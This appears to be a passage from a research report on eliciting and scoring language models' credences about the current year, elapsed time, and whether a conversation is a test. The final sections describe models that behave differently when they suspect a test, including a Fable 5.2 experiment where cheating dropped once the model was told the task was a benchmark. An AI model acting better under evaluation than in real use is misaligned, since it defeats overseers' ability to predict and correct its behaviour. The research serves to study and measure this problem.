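An evaluator can also infer a probability from the bets a model accepts. Suppose a bet gains r points if it is 2026 and loses one point otherwise. A model that maximizes its expected points and has credence p that it is 2026 should accept if pr > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(r + 1). If it accepts when r is 4 but declines when r is 2, p is between 1/5 and 1/3. This method needs only the model's text output, but narrowing the range takes more questions.

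A model's decisions at different thresholds may not fit any single credence. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for decisions at nine thresholds and checked whether each model switched only once as the threshold rose. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always did. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on task difficulty, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 45% to 71%.

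Models can also misunderstand the bet. When Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o for fair odds that its answer was correct, it gave even odds 55% of the time, and 81% of the time with a shorter prompt. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) instead let models choose how much of a fictional currency to stake. Models were correct about 99% of the time when they staked at least 40,000 coins, and much less often when they staked little. The size of the stake was therefore informative, but an evaluator would need labelled cases to convert it to a probability.

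For self-locating questions, the evaluator must also specify which copies' bets pay out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a prompt is sent once or ten times. The best odds to accept depend on whether every copy's bet pays out or only one per toss, so the odds a model accepts don't reveal its credence unless the evaluator knows which payout rule it assumed.

### Inferring the probability from another task

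Some tasks don't mention the proposition, but their answers depend on it. A user might say she was born on 1 January 2000 and ask how old she is. An answer of 26 suggests the model is treating the year as 2026, and the share of such answers over many runs gives a rough probability for that year. The tense in which a model writes about a dated event can serve the same purpose, as can its guess about why a user sent a message. These tasks need only text, and they don't mention the current year or a test in the model's input.

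However, the answer may instead come from an arithmetic mistake, or from repeating an age that was correct when someone wrote the training data. The sampling problems described above also apply, since a model that assigns 2026 only slightly more probability than 2025 may still answer 26 every time.

Sentence completion is another indirect task. Mondal and colleagues gave models a description of a fair die that ended with "The die lands on face" and read the probabilities of the next token. The models gave 1 far too high a probability, even when they correctly gave the probability of each face as 1/6. A completion of "The current year is" could similarly reflect which years are common in the training data.

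### How far the methods agree

Ghosh and colleagues directly compared three methods on 842 questions. For each question, they took a confidence label from the model, the output of an activation classifier and the agreement among ten sampled answers, and converted each into a probability that the model's answer was correct.

| Method | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
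|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label in words | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Activation classifier | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.202, so all three methods contained useful information. The labels had the best calibration and the worst Brier score because they stayed near the base rate and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling had twice their resolution, at about ten times the cost of a single answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a similar pattern from earlier work, in which activation classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. (AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

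A model's stated confidence has sometimes been unrelated to its token probabilities. On the logic questions in Pawitan and Holmes's experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo claimed 100% confidence in every answer, so their stated confidence did not vary with the token probabilities.

Models' choices track their token probabilities somewhat better. Ackerman gave models a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. For the best model, these decisions had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the uncertainty in its token probabilities, after controlling for surface signs of difficulty. OpenAI's models usually answered too many questions themselves, so inferring their confidence from how often they passed would overestimate it.

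Newer models' choices agree much more closely with their stated probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models with 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision given a threshold, a bet or the penalties for errors. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

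Reasoning also affects how often a model's decisions match its stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues gave models data from which they could calculate the correct probability, then asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. GPT-5.5's decisions matched its stated probabilities 98.4% of the time with medium reasoning and 87.0% without reasoning. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 its stated probability without the original data. Its decisions then matched 100% of the time with reasoning and 87.7% without. This suggests that GPT-5.5 has trouble applying a decision rule without reasoning, although it may also have failed to adopt the probability it was given.

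Two answers can agree closely even if both omit something. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability and a decision in four medical tasks, and tested whether the decision helped predict the diagnosis beyond what the probability already predicted. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of the smaller estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero, but in a separate statistical test the decision added information to the probability in all 16 combinations of model and task.

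The amount of disagreement also depends on whether each repeat reuses the model's reasoning or generates it again. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An evaluator who asks for both a number and a decision should therefore choose whether to ask for them after the same reasoning or in separate runs.

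### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

By default, a language model gains nothing from a better score, so describing the scoring rule in the prompt may not change the probabilities it reports. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling models that their reports would be evaluated with the Brier score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's reports changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed considerably more. The lack of an effect on GPT-5 doesn't prove that its reports were honest, because a model that ignores incentives would respond the same way.

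*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied a case where the payoff encouraged exaggeration. A model reported its confidence in a candidate, and a selection step kept only the candidates with the highest reports. The experiment varied the payoff in the prompt while holding the candidate, the evidence and the initial confidence fixed. A payoff based on the Brier score reduced the upward shift in the reports to 0.070. Some shift may have remained because overstating a credence by 0.07 adds only 0.07², or 0.0049, to the expected penalty, which a better chance of selection might outweigh.

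Sun and colleagues also asked for probabilities under a quadratic scoring rule, but they did not compare these with reports from a prompt that omitted the rule, so their results don't show whether mentioning it helped. For a repeated self-locating question, the prompt needs to state the weighting as well as the rule.

### Sleeping Beauty as a puzzle and as a situation

"What should Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads be?" is a question about a puzzle, even if the prompt tells the model to imagine that it is Sleeping Beauty. The answer does not depend on when or where the model is running, so it cannot be labeled from server logs. A grader has to pick 1/3 or 1/2 as the correct answer, and the grade then measures agreement with that choice.

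There appears to be no published test of language models on Sleeping Beauty itself. Pawitan and Holmes ran a comparable test with 46 statistical puzzles and paradoxes. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 solved between 52% and 61% of them, compared with 39% for guessing. Pawitan and Holmes point out that it is hard to tell whether a model worked out the answer to a well-known puzzle or remembered it.

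An evaluator can change the numbers in the Sleeping Beauty problem so that the model is less able to answer from memory. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, and Beauty wakes twice after heads and seven times after tails. The best report for heads is (0.3 × 2)/(0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 7), or about 0.11, under summed scoring and 0.3 under averaged scoring. A reply of 1/3 would suggest that the model had repeated the well-known answer to the original problem.

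To test a model's report about its own situation, the evaluator has to run the procedure. She tosses the coin, sends the prompt twice or seven times in separate conversations, and labels each report with the result of its toss so that she can check calibration. Asking for "heads" or "tails" instead of a probability would still require choosing weights. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that in the original problem, someone who always says "heads" is right at about a third of the wakings but in half of the experiments.

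A model could do well on one task and badly on the other. It might calculate 0.11 for Beauty but treat any prompt about a coin as hypothetical and report 0.3 in the real experiment. It might also report a calibrated number from habit, without being able to explain the puzzle.

### Checks that need no labels

Some errors in a model's probabilities can be detected without knowing the truth. If a model gives 0.70 to "It is now 2026" and 0.45 to "It is not now 2026", the total is 1.15 instead of 1. A bettor could sell the model two bets at those probabilities, each paying 0.5 if its statement is true. The bettor would collect 0.575 and pay out 0.5 whichever statement was true, for a certain profit of 0.075. Probabilities for different years should add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the list includes "some other year".

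In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence in 15 models by the largest guaranteed profit of this kind. They asked about 14 related outcomes for a stock's next-day return, with a separate conversation for each outcome. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

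A model's probability should not change when a question is reworded or an irrelevant remark is added. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased incoherence. An uninformed guess of 70% from the user had one of the largest effects of the remarks tested. Averaging five repeats helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical each time. Asking about all 14 outcomes in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence, but this doesn't show that the model would be coherent when asked one question at a time.

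Yamin and colleagues used another check, which tests whether a model's probability before it sees a clue equals the average of its probabilities for each possible value of the clue, weighted by how likely each value is. In the 200-context example, a fifth of the inputs contain the odd phrase, so a model that doesn't yet know whether the phrase is present should report 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. Across their medical tasks, language models usually broke this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical model did.

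Self-locating questions complicate these checks, because asking the question can change the evidence. A model asked "Is it now 2027?" may reasonably raise its probability for 2027, since the question suggests that someone thinks that year is possible. If separate prompts about 2025, 2026 and 2027 produce a total above 1, the prompts may be partly the cause. The correct answer can also change between a question and its negation. If both are asked in turn in one conversation, "Is this the first response in the conversation?" may be true for the first and false for the second. The evaluator should ask the two questions in separate conversations that are otherwise identical, then repeat the check with both in one prompt.

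Passing every check is no evidence of accuracy. A model that is certain in every context that the year is 2024 is perfectly coherent.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what the evaluator can access.

| Access | Main measure | Additional measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated probability, averaged over several wordings | Decisions at several thresholds |
| Text only, and the model will not give a number | Share of "yes" over several wordings, with the sampling correction | An indirect task |
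| Text and token probabilities | Stated probability | Probability of "yes", with both orders of the options |
| Model weights | Stated probability or probability of "yes" | Activation classifier, compared with one that sees only the words |

For a capable model that can reason before it answers, the stated probability is a sensible default, since Smolin and Wilder found that it predicted most of what such models would choose. For small models, evidence from Ghosh and colleagues favours sampling, if the evaluator's budget allows. Sampling fifty answers per context keeps the added Brier penalty at or below 0.005.

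The activation classifier is most useful for checking whether a poor report comes from missing information. If the classifier separates tests from real use much better than the model's reports do, and word frequencies alone do not, the activations contain information that the reports leave out.

An evaluator with enough labelled contexts should use some to choose the method and correct its scale, and the rest to compute the final score. Trying all six methods on the same contexts and reporting only the best result would make the model look better than it is.

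## Asking a model what year it is

The date is the easiest self-locating fact to score, because the server clock provides a label for every response. Without a date in its input, a model has to rely on its training and tends to give a year close to its training cutoff.

### Why the answer tends to be too early

The latest date that a model's training data describes as the present is near the training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the cutoff cannot be later than the model's release, and people outside the company that made the model can use it only after that release. A model that gives its cutoff as the current date can therefore be too early but not too late, so its errors don't cancel out across users.

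The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release varies a lot. Dates in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) put it at about five months for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and about 16 months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The time of year also affects whether the cutoff year is still the right answer. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Fable 5's data run to January 2026. The model came out that June, so "2026" is right for about its first seven months. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a cutoff of January 2025 and came out in May 2026, so "2025" has been wrong since its release.

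A model can't correct for the gap just by adding a few months to its cutoff, because its estimate of that cutoff may be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on dated facts. The model's accuracy fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still reported knowledge of events up to early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, perhaps because different stages of training used data from different periods.

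### Verb tense and the direct question

The most detailed study of this problem, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), estimated each model's current year in two ways.

The tense task gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compares the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". The researchers repeat this with many different years and take the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present and future forms combined.

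The direct question uses ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" The researchers take the model's most likely answer to each and average the ten.

They ran the tense task on 13 base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The year it gave differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It was exact for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. An older method, which looks for the dated version of a text that the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense task's average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. With the month added, the task gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, about five years after its cutoff.

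Asking base models directly what year it is works badly. The table shows the answers from two sizes of OLMo2, an open model whose training data end in December 2023.

| Model and stage | Average direct answer | Spread across prompts (standard deviation) | Probability of the answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, base | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
| OLMo2-7B, base | 2016 | 3.8 years | 5.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, after instruction training | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
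| OLMo2-7B, after instruction training | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |

To test what instruction training contributes, van Adrichem and colleagues retrained OLMo2-1B on altered instruction data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on a single answer, but that answer was 2021, with a probability of only 19%. When they added 200 to every year in the data, the model answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, and the years in the instruction data largely determine what it is.

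The confidence of 50% to 60% is not calibrated for users. The OLMo2 models came out after 2023 ended, so "it is 2023" was false in every public conversation with them. A report of 0.6 for that proposition receives a Brier penalty of 0.36 every time.

Next, the researchers put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the input, for every target year from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a dated system prompt, the direct answer matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the tense-based year matched it only 1.7% of the time. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target was.

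Larger models from other families also had trouble with tense. Qwen3.5-27B always answered the direct question correctly, but its tense-based year was right for 53.3% of targets, the highest share of any model tested. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the direct question and 1.1% on tense. Gemma3-4B was unusual in scoring higher on tense (39.9%) than on the direct question (23.1%).

Editing the model's weights could shift either measure without a matching shift in the other. An edit aimed at tense brought the tense-based year within six years of all eight targets, but the direct answer stayed at 2022 or 2023. When the edit was aimed at the direct answer, that answer matched all eight targets exactly, while the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

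### Which answer is the model's credence?

When a system prompt sets the year to 1988, the OLMo2-1B model trained with dated prompts answers "1988" but still uses past-tense verbs for 2005. It is therefore unclear whether the model believes the year is 1988.

The two measures can disagree even if the model has a single consistent set of credences. Suppose a model has credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 that it is 2025, 2026 and 2027, and uses the past tense for a year with probability equal to its credence that the year is over. Its most likely direct answer is 2025. It uses the past tense with probability 0.6 for 2025 and 0.25 for 2026, so its tense-based year is 2026. The results differ because the direct question measures the most likely year and the tense task measures the median.

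This can't explain a gap of more than 30 years, though. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to 1988, then 1988 should be both its most likely year and its median.

A better explanation is that the two tasks can concern different speakers. A base model predicts text by unknown authors, and the tense of "In 2019 there was" depends on when the author wrote it. The tense-based year could be a reasonable estimate of when a typical author was writing, but it is weak evidence of when the model is running. This explanation is weaker for a chat model, which writes its own reply and should use the tense that fits the date it was given.

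A model that can state the date may still not use it to interpret words whose meaning depends on the date. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes models answering "yes" to its title question and to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. People would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The author saw this in versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, but tested few cases systematically.

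A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating its actual credence, which assumes that it has one. If the tense task and the direct question disagree this much, the model may not have a single credence to elicit. The evaluator can still score either measure against the server clock, as long as she reports which one she used. If users will rely on the model to calculate ages, she should prefer a measure based on ages to either.

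### The calibrated answer

Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025, people use it from July 2026 to December 2027 with the same number of queries every month, and nothing in the input reveals the date. Six of the 18 months are in 2026 and 12 are in 2027, so the calibrated credences are 1/3 for 2026 and 2/3 for 2027, counting each query once. The credence for 2025, the cutoff year, should be 0.

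Now suppose the model instead reports 0.6 for 2025, 0.3 for 2026 and 0.1 for 2027. The Brier score extends to several options by adding up the squared error for each one. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, notes that with two options this is twice the ordinary Brier score. The penalty is

- 0.6² + (1 − 0.3)² + 0.1² = 0.86 if it is 2026
- 0.6² + 0.3² + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.26 if it is 2027.

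The expected penalty is (1/3) × 0.86 + (2/3) × 1.26, or about 1.127. The calibrated report has a penalty of 8/9 in 2026 and 2/9 in 2027, for an expected penalty of 0.444, the lowest possible without a clue to the date.

This version of the Brier score ignores the order of the years. If it is 2027, a model that is certain it is 2025 and a model that is certain it is 2026 both get a penalty of 2. But when a model calculates an age or a deadline, being off by two years is usually more harmful than being off by one.

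The ranked probability score takes the order of the years into account by scoring cumulative probabilities. For each year except the last, it totals the probabilities of that year and all earlier ones, applies the ordinary Brier score to the total, and then adds the Brier scores together. With three years, it scores the model's probabilities for "it is 2025 or earlier" and "it is 2026 or earlier". Each Brier score is strictly proper for its total, and the two totals determine the whole report, so the sum of the scores is also strictly proper. Galdran (2023) discusses the score for grading medical images, where confusing neighbouring stages of a disease is a smaller mistake than confusing distant ones.

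The report of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has cumulative probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If it is 2026, the first statement is false and the second is true, so the penalty is 0.6² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.37. If it is 2027, both are false and the penalty is 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17. The expected penalty is about 0.903, compared with 0.222 for the calibrated report. The table adds three reports that each assign probability 1 to a single year.

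| Report for 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 1.667 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.127 | 0.903 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.222 |

The two scores rank the second and third rows differently. The uncertain report centred on 2025 does better under the Brier score, while certainty about 2026, which is never more than a year off, does better under the ranked probability score. Both give the best score to the same report, as all strictly proper rules must. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructs other strictly proper rules that depend on distance, so an evaluator who wants to penalize distant errors has several to choose from.

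### When people ask

A model's use may not stay constant, because many people try it soon after its release and move to a newer one later. The table covers the same 18 months, but with declining use.

| Pattern of use | Credence for 2026 | Credence for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Each half-year has half as many queries as the one before | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Each quarter has half as many queries as the one before | 0.76 | 0.24 |

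In the last case, a model that still reports 1/3 and 2/3 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.730, compared with 0.363 for the best report. When the developer trains the model, she doesn't know the pattern of use or when the model will be withdrawn, so she has to forecast both. If use stayed constant until December 2028, the credences would be 0.2 for 2026 and 0.4 each for 2027 and 2028.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that the gap between training cutoff and release has been shrinking, so past gaps are an imperfect guide. A model that learned the typical gap from older models could overcorrect and guess too late a date.

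Even the best report matches the frequencies only over the whole period of use. In October 2026, "it is 2026" is true every time, although the model gives it a probability of only 1/3. A test run over a short period therefore can't show whether the model has allowed for its release lag.

### When a model rejects the date

Telling a model the date doesn't always solve the problem, because some models have rejected it. The best-known case involved Gemini 3 in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release and told it the date. It insisted that the year was 2024 and accused him of trickery, even after he showed it news articles and screenshots. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted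 the date once it could look things up.

Access to search didn't always help. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on questions about recent news. The input gave the date as February 12, 2026, but the model called its search results "almost certainly simulated". Its final answers were usually reasonable, so anyone reading only those would have missed the problem. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another writer asked the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter and found that its reasoning treated 2025 as the date of a fictional scenario. Users complained of similar behavior from the earlier Gemini 2.5 in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

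These are anecdotes, and none of them includes a probability, but a simple calculation shows how a bad starting credence could produce such behaviour. Suppose a model thinks it is either 2024 or 2025. It assumes that everyone in 2025 gives the correct year and that 5% of people in 2024 falsely claim it is 2025. If its credence in 2025 starts at 0.02, then after a user says it is 2025 it should be

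0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

The model should still give the user's claim a probability below 0.5. If its credence starts at 0.9 instead, which is more sensible for a model with a 2024 cutoff, the same calculation gives about 0.99. The model needs a higher starting credence that people are using it after its cutoff, rather than more trust in the user.

A model can also be right to reject a date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed the date in models' system prompts and measured the effect on standard tests. Llama's prompt template states a cutoff of December 2023 just above the date, so an earlier date contradicts it. Setting the date to 25 February 1941 lowered a Llama model's multiple-choice accuracy by 18.8 percentage points. The drop was only 5.2 points when the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters instead of written replies, which suggests that the model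 was refusing questions it could still answer correctly. Mistral, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss also received dates before their stated cutoffs but showed no such loss from refusals. An evaluator who uses false dates to test whether a model follows its input should therefore choose dates after the cutoff.

### How much time has passed

A model that knows when a conversation began may still not know what time it is now. "More than ten minutes have passed since I started this task" is another self-locating proposition that an evaluator can label true or false using a clock.

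Early results were poor. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* asked models to forecast how many seconds they would need for a task. The median forecast was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents that could check a clock while they worked. Their forecasts of how long 222 tasks would take were off by a typical factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high. Estimates after the fact were much better, but only because the agents could find timestamps in their own records. With the full record, Sol was off by a typical factor of 1.07. Without the timestamps and other time cues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.38 and the other two by about 2.6. Much of this error came from short exam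 questions. On the longer tasks, all three were within a factor of about two, so the rest of the record contains some information about time.

Text length is one such clue. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* asked models which of two responses had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by picking the longer text. When token counts and timestamps were added showing that the longer response had taken less time, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, was right only 12.9% of the time, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 99.1%.

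Models often fail to take timestamps into account even when they are given them. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, gave 18 models conversations in which an agent had looked something up, such as a stock price, and the user later asked about it again. The agent could repeat the lookup or rely on the old result. They varied the time between messages and compared the models' choices with people's. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this was unavoidable, because conversations with short and long gaps looked identical. But even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%. The Qwen3 models tested mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of their written reasoning, and most models simply made more lookups as conversations got longer.

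Models can also fail to act on elapsed time that they could calculate. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used up time at 150 words per minute, and both copies knew this. They reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when each message came with the time remaining. When the limit was on turns instead of time, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the countdown may have helped partly by drawing attention to the deadline.

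These experiments recorded single estimates or actions, so they can't show whether a model's uncertainty is well calibrated. An evaluator could instead ask for the probabilities that a task took less than a minute, one to ten minutes, ten to sixty minutes, or more than an hour, and grade the answer with the ranked probability score. A model without timestamps could get a fairly good score by spreading its probability over neighbouring ranges.

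## Asking a model whether it is being tested

Whether a conversation is a test depends on why someone started it, so it can't be checked against a clock the way the year can. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers have mostly measured it by checking whether models rank tests as more likely to be tests than real conversations are. This does not show whether a model is right nine times out of ten when it gives a probability of 0.9.

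### Why the answer matters

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave with users, but the prediction can fail if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it treats as tests and in 10% of those it treats as real. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the developer will see violations in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate among users will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%.

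*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, found that all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

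A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 may have the same explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The model learned the test's purpose as well as that it was being tested, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's. However, the experiment tried only one line in one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

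An evaluator may therefore want a model to report both the probability that the conversation is a test and, assuming it is one, the probability of each thing it might measure. She knows what her own tests measure, so she can score the second report with the multiclass Brier score.

### Votes on a transcript

In the usual procedure, a model called the judge reads the transcript of a conversation, followed by a probe question such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" The judge has to choose between test and real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, record each answer as a vote v, which is 1 for a test and 0 for real use, and average the votes over K questions:

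P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K.

Despite its name, P(eval) is a share of votes, not a probability stated by the judge. With five questions, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Because it counts yes-or-no answers, a judge with a credence of only 0.6 may produce a 1.

P(eval) can also be close to one half when the judge has no doubt, because the questions are about different things. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks made of real software bugs or office tasks. It almost never voted "test" when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but it voted "test" at least 89% of the time when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. Both answers are reasonable for such benchmarks. If two of five questions are about motivation and three about origin, a judge certain of all the facts will produce a P(eval) of 0.6.

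Judging a transcript is also a different task from judging one's own situation. "The conversation in this transcript was a test" is not self-locating for the judge, because it has the same truth value whoever reads it, like the earlier example "Response 4417 was produced in 2026". "This conversation is a test" is self-locating, and it is always true for the judge, because the researcher is measuring the judge's answers. A judge that took the question to be about its own situation would be right to vote "test" every time, even after transcripts of real conversations.

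The judge also has different information from a model taking part in the conversation. It may read the whole conversation, while the participant has to act on what has arrived so far. Another model may have written the replies it reads. When Li and colleagues replayed agents' work, the judge saw past tool use in the text but had no working tools. Preliminary trials on two open-weight models found similar results for the outside and inside versions of the question, so these differences may not matter much in practice. But a good score on transcripts doesn't establish that a model would reach the same conclusion in the middle of a task.

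### From a pilot to a benchmark

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, describes a pilot with 198 samples and 162 wordings of the probe question. The samples included benchmark questions, chat histories and records of agents at work. Its three authors rated how realistic each sample looked and used their average rating as the ground truth. The answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with these ratings at about 0.6 on chats and 0.8 on agent records, and with each other at about 0.9. OpenAI's o3-mini did worst, partly because it often refused to answer or said it was uncertain.

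The pilot also checked calibration, by asking ten of the questions several times per sample. Single wordings had "dubious calibration", but their mean was more reasonable. Some improvement is guaranteed if one measures it with the Brier score. Let q₁ to q_K be the probabilities from K wordings, q̄ their mean and y the label. Then

average of (q_k − y)² = (q̄ − y)² + average of (q_k − q̄)².

The left side is the average penalty across the wordings, and the first term on the right is the penalty for their mean. The mean's penalty is lower by exactly the variance between wordings. For example, if three wordings produce probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a real conversation is a test, their penalties average 0.42, while their mean of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.36. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share, and the models in the pilot tended to call samples unreal.

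The labels are a larger problem. The three authors often disagreed, and they rated samples by how they looked, not by why someone had sent them. A real request that looked artificial would therefore count against a model that correctly called it real. The pilot shows that models and people have similar impressions of what a test looks like, but not that the models are calibrated.

Joe Needham and colleagues developed the project into *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), which uses 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, labeled by source. According to Li and colleagues, the best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work (0.5 is chance). Needham and colleagues chose five questions from a pool of 28 because those five worked well and cheaply for GPT-4.1, then used them for every model.

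*EvalDetectBench* instead chooses questions separately for each judge. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 of tests and 333 real, and tested 12 judges. They assembled 20 questions, including four of Needham and colleagues' five, and searched for the set of up to five that gave each judge the highest AUROC on a fifth of the transcripts. Using the same set for every judge lowered AUROC by as much as 0.08.

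| Judges | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 and 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

For each of the three companies, the newest model scored highest. All of these judges are several releases old, so current models may well do better.

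The judges responded partly to things unrelated to the sender's purpose. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real coding conversations written by the same six models. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in P(eval), and every judge found the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. The effect remained when the judge's own model regenerated up to nine of the last messages.

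To check whether the users' tasks were responsible, Li and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation and had the judge answer it. The order then reversed, and the tasks that users had given Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests. In the original conversations, Opus 4.5's writing style had outweighed this effect. If an evaluator takes all her tests from one model and all her real conversations from another, a judge that only recognizes style could therefore get a high AUROC. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations written by the judge's own model family.

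### Considering the possibility

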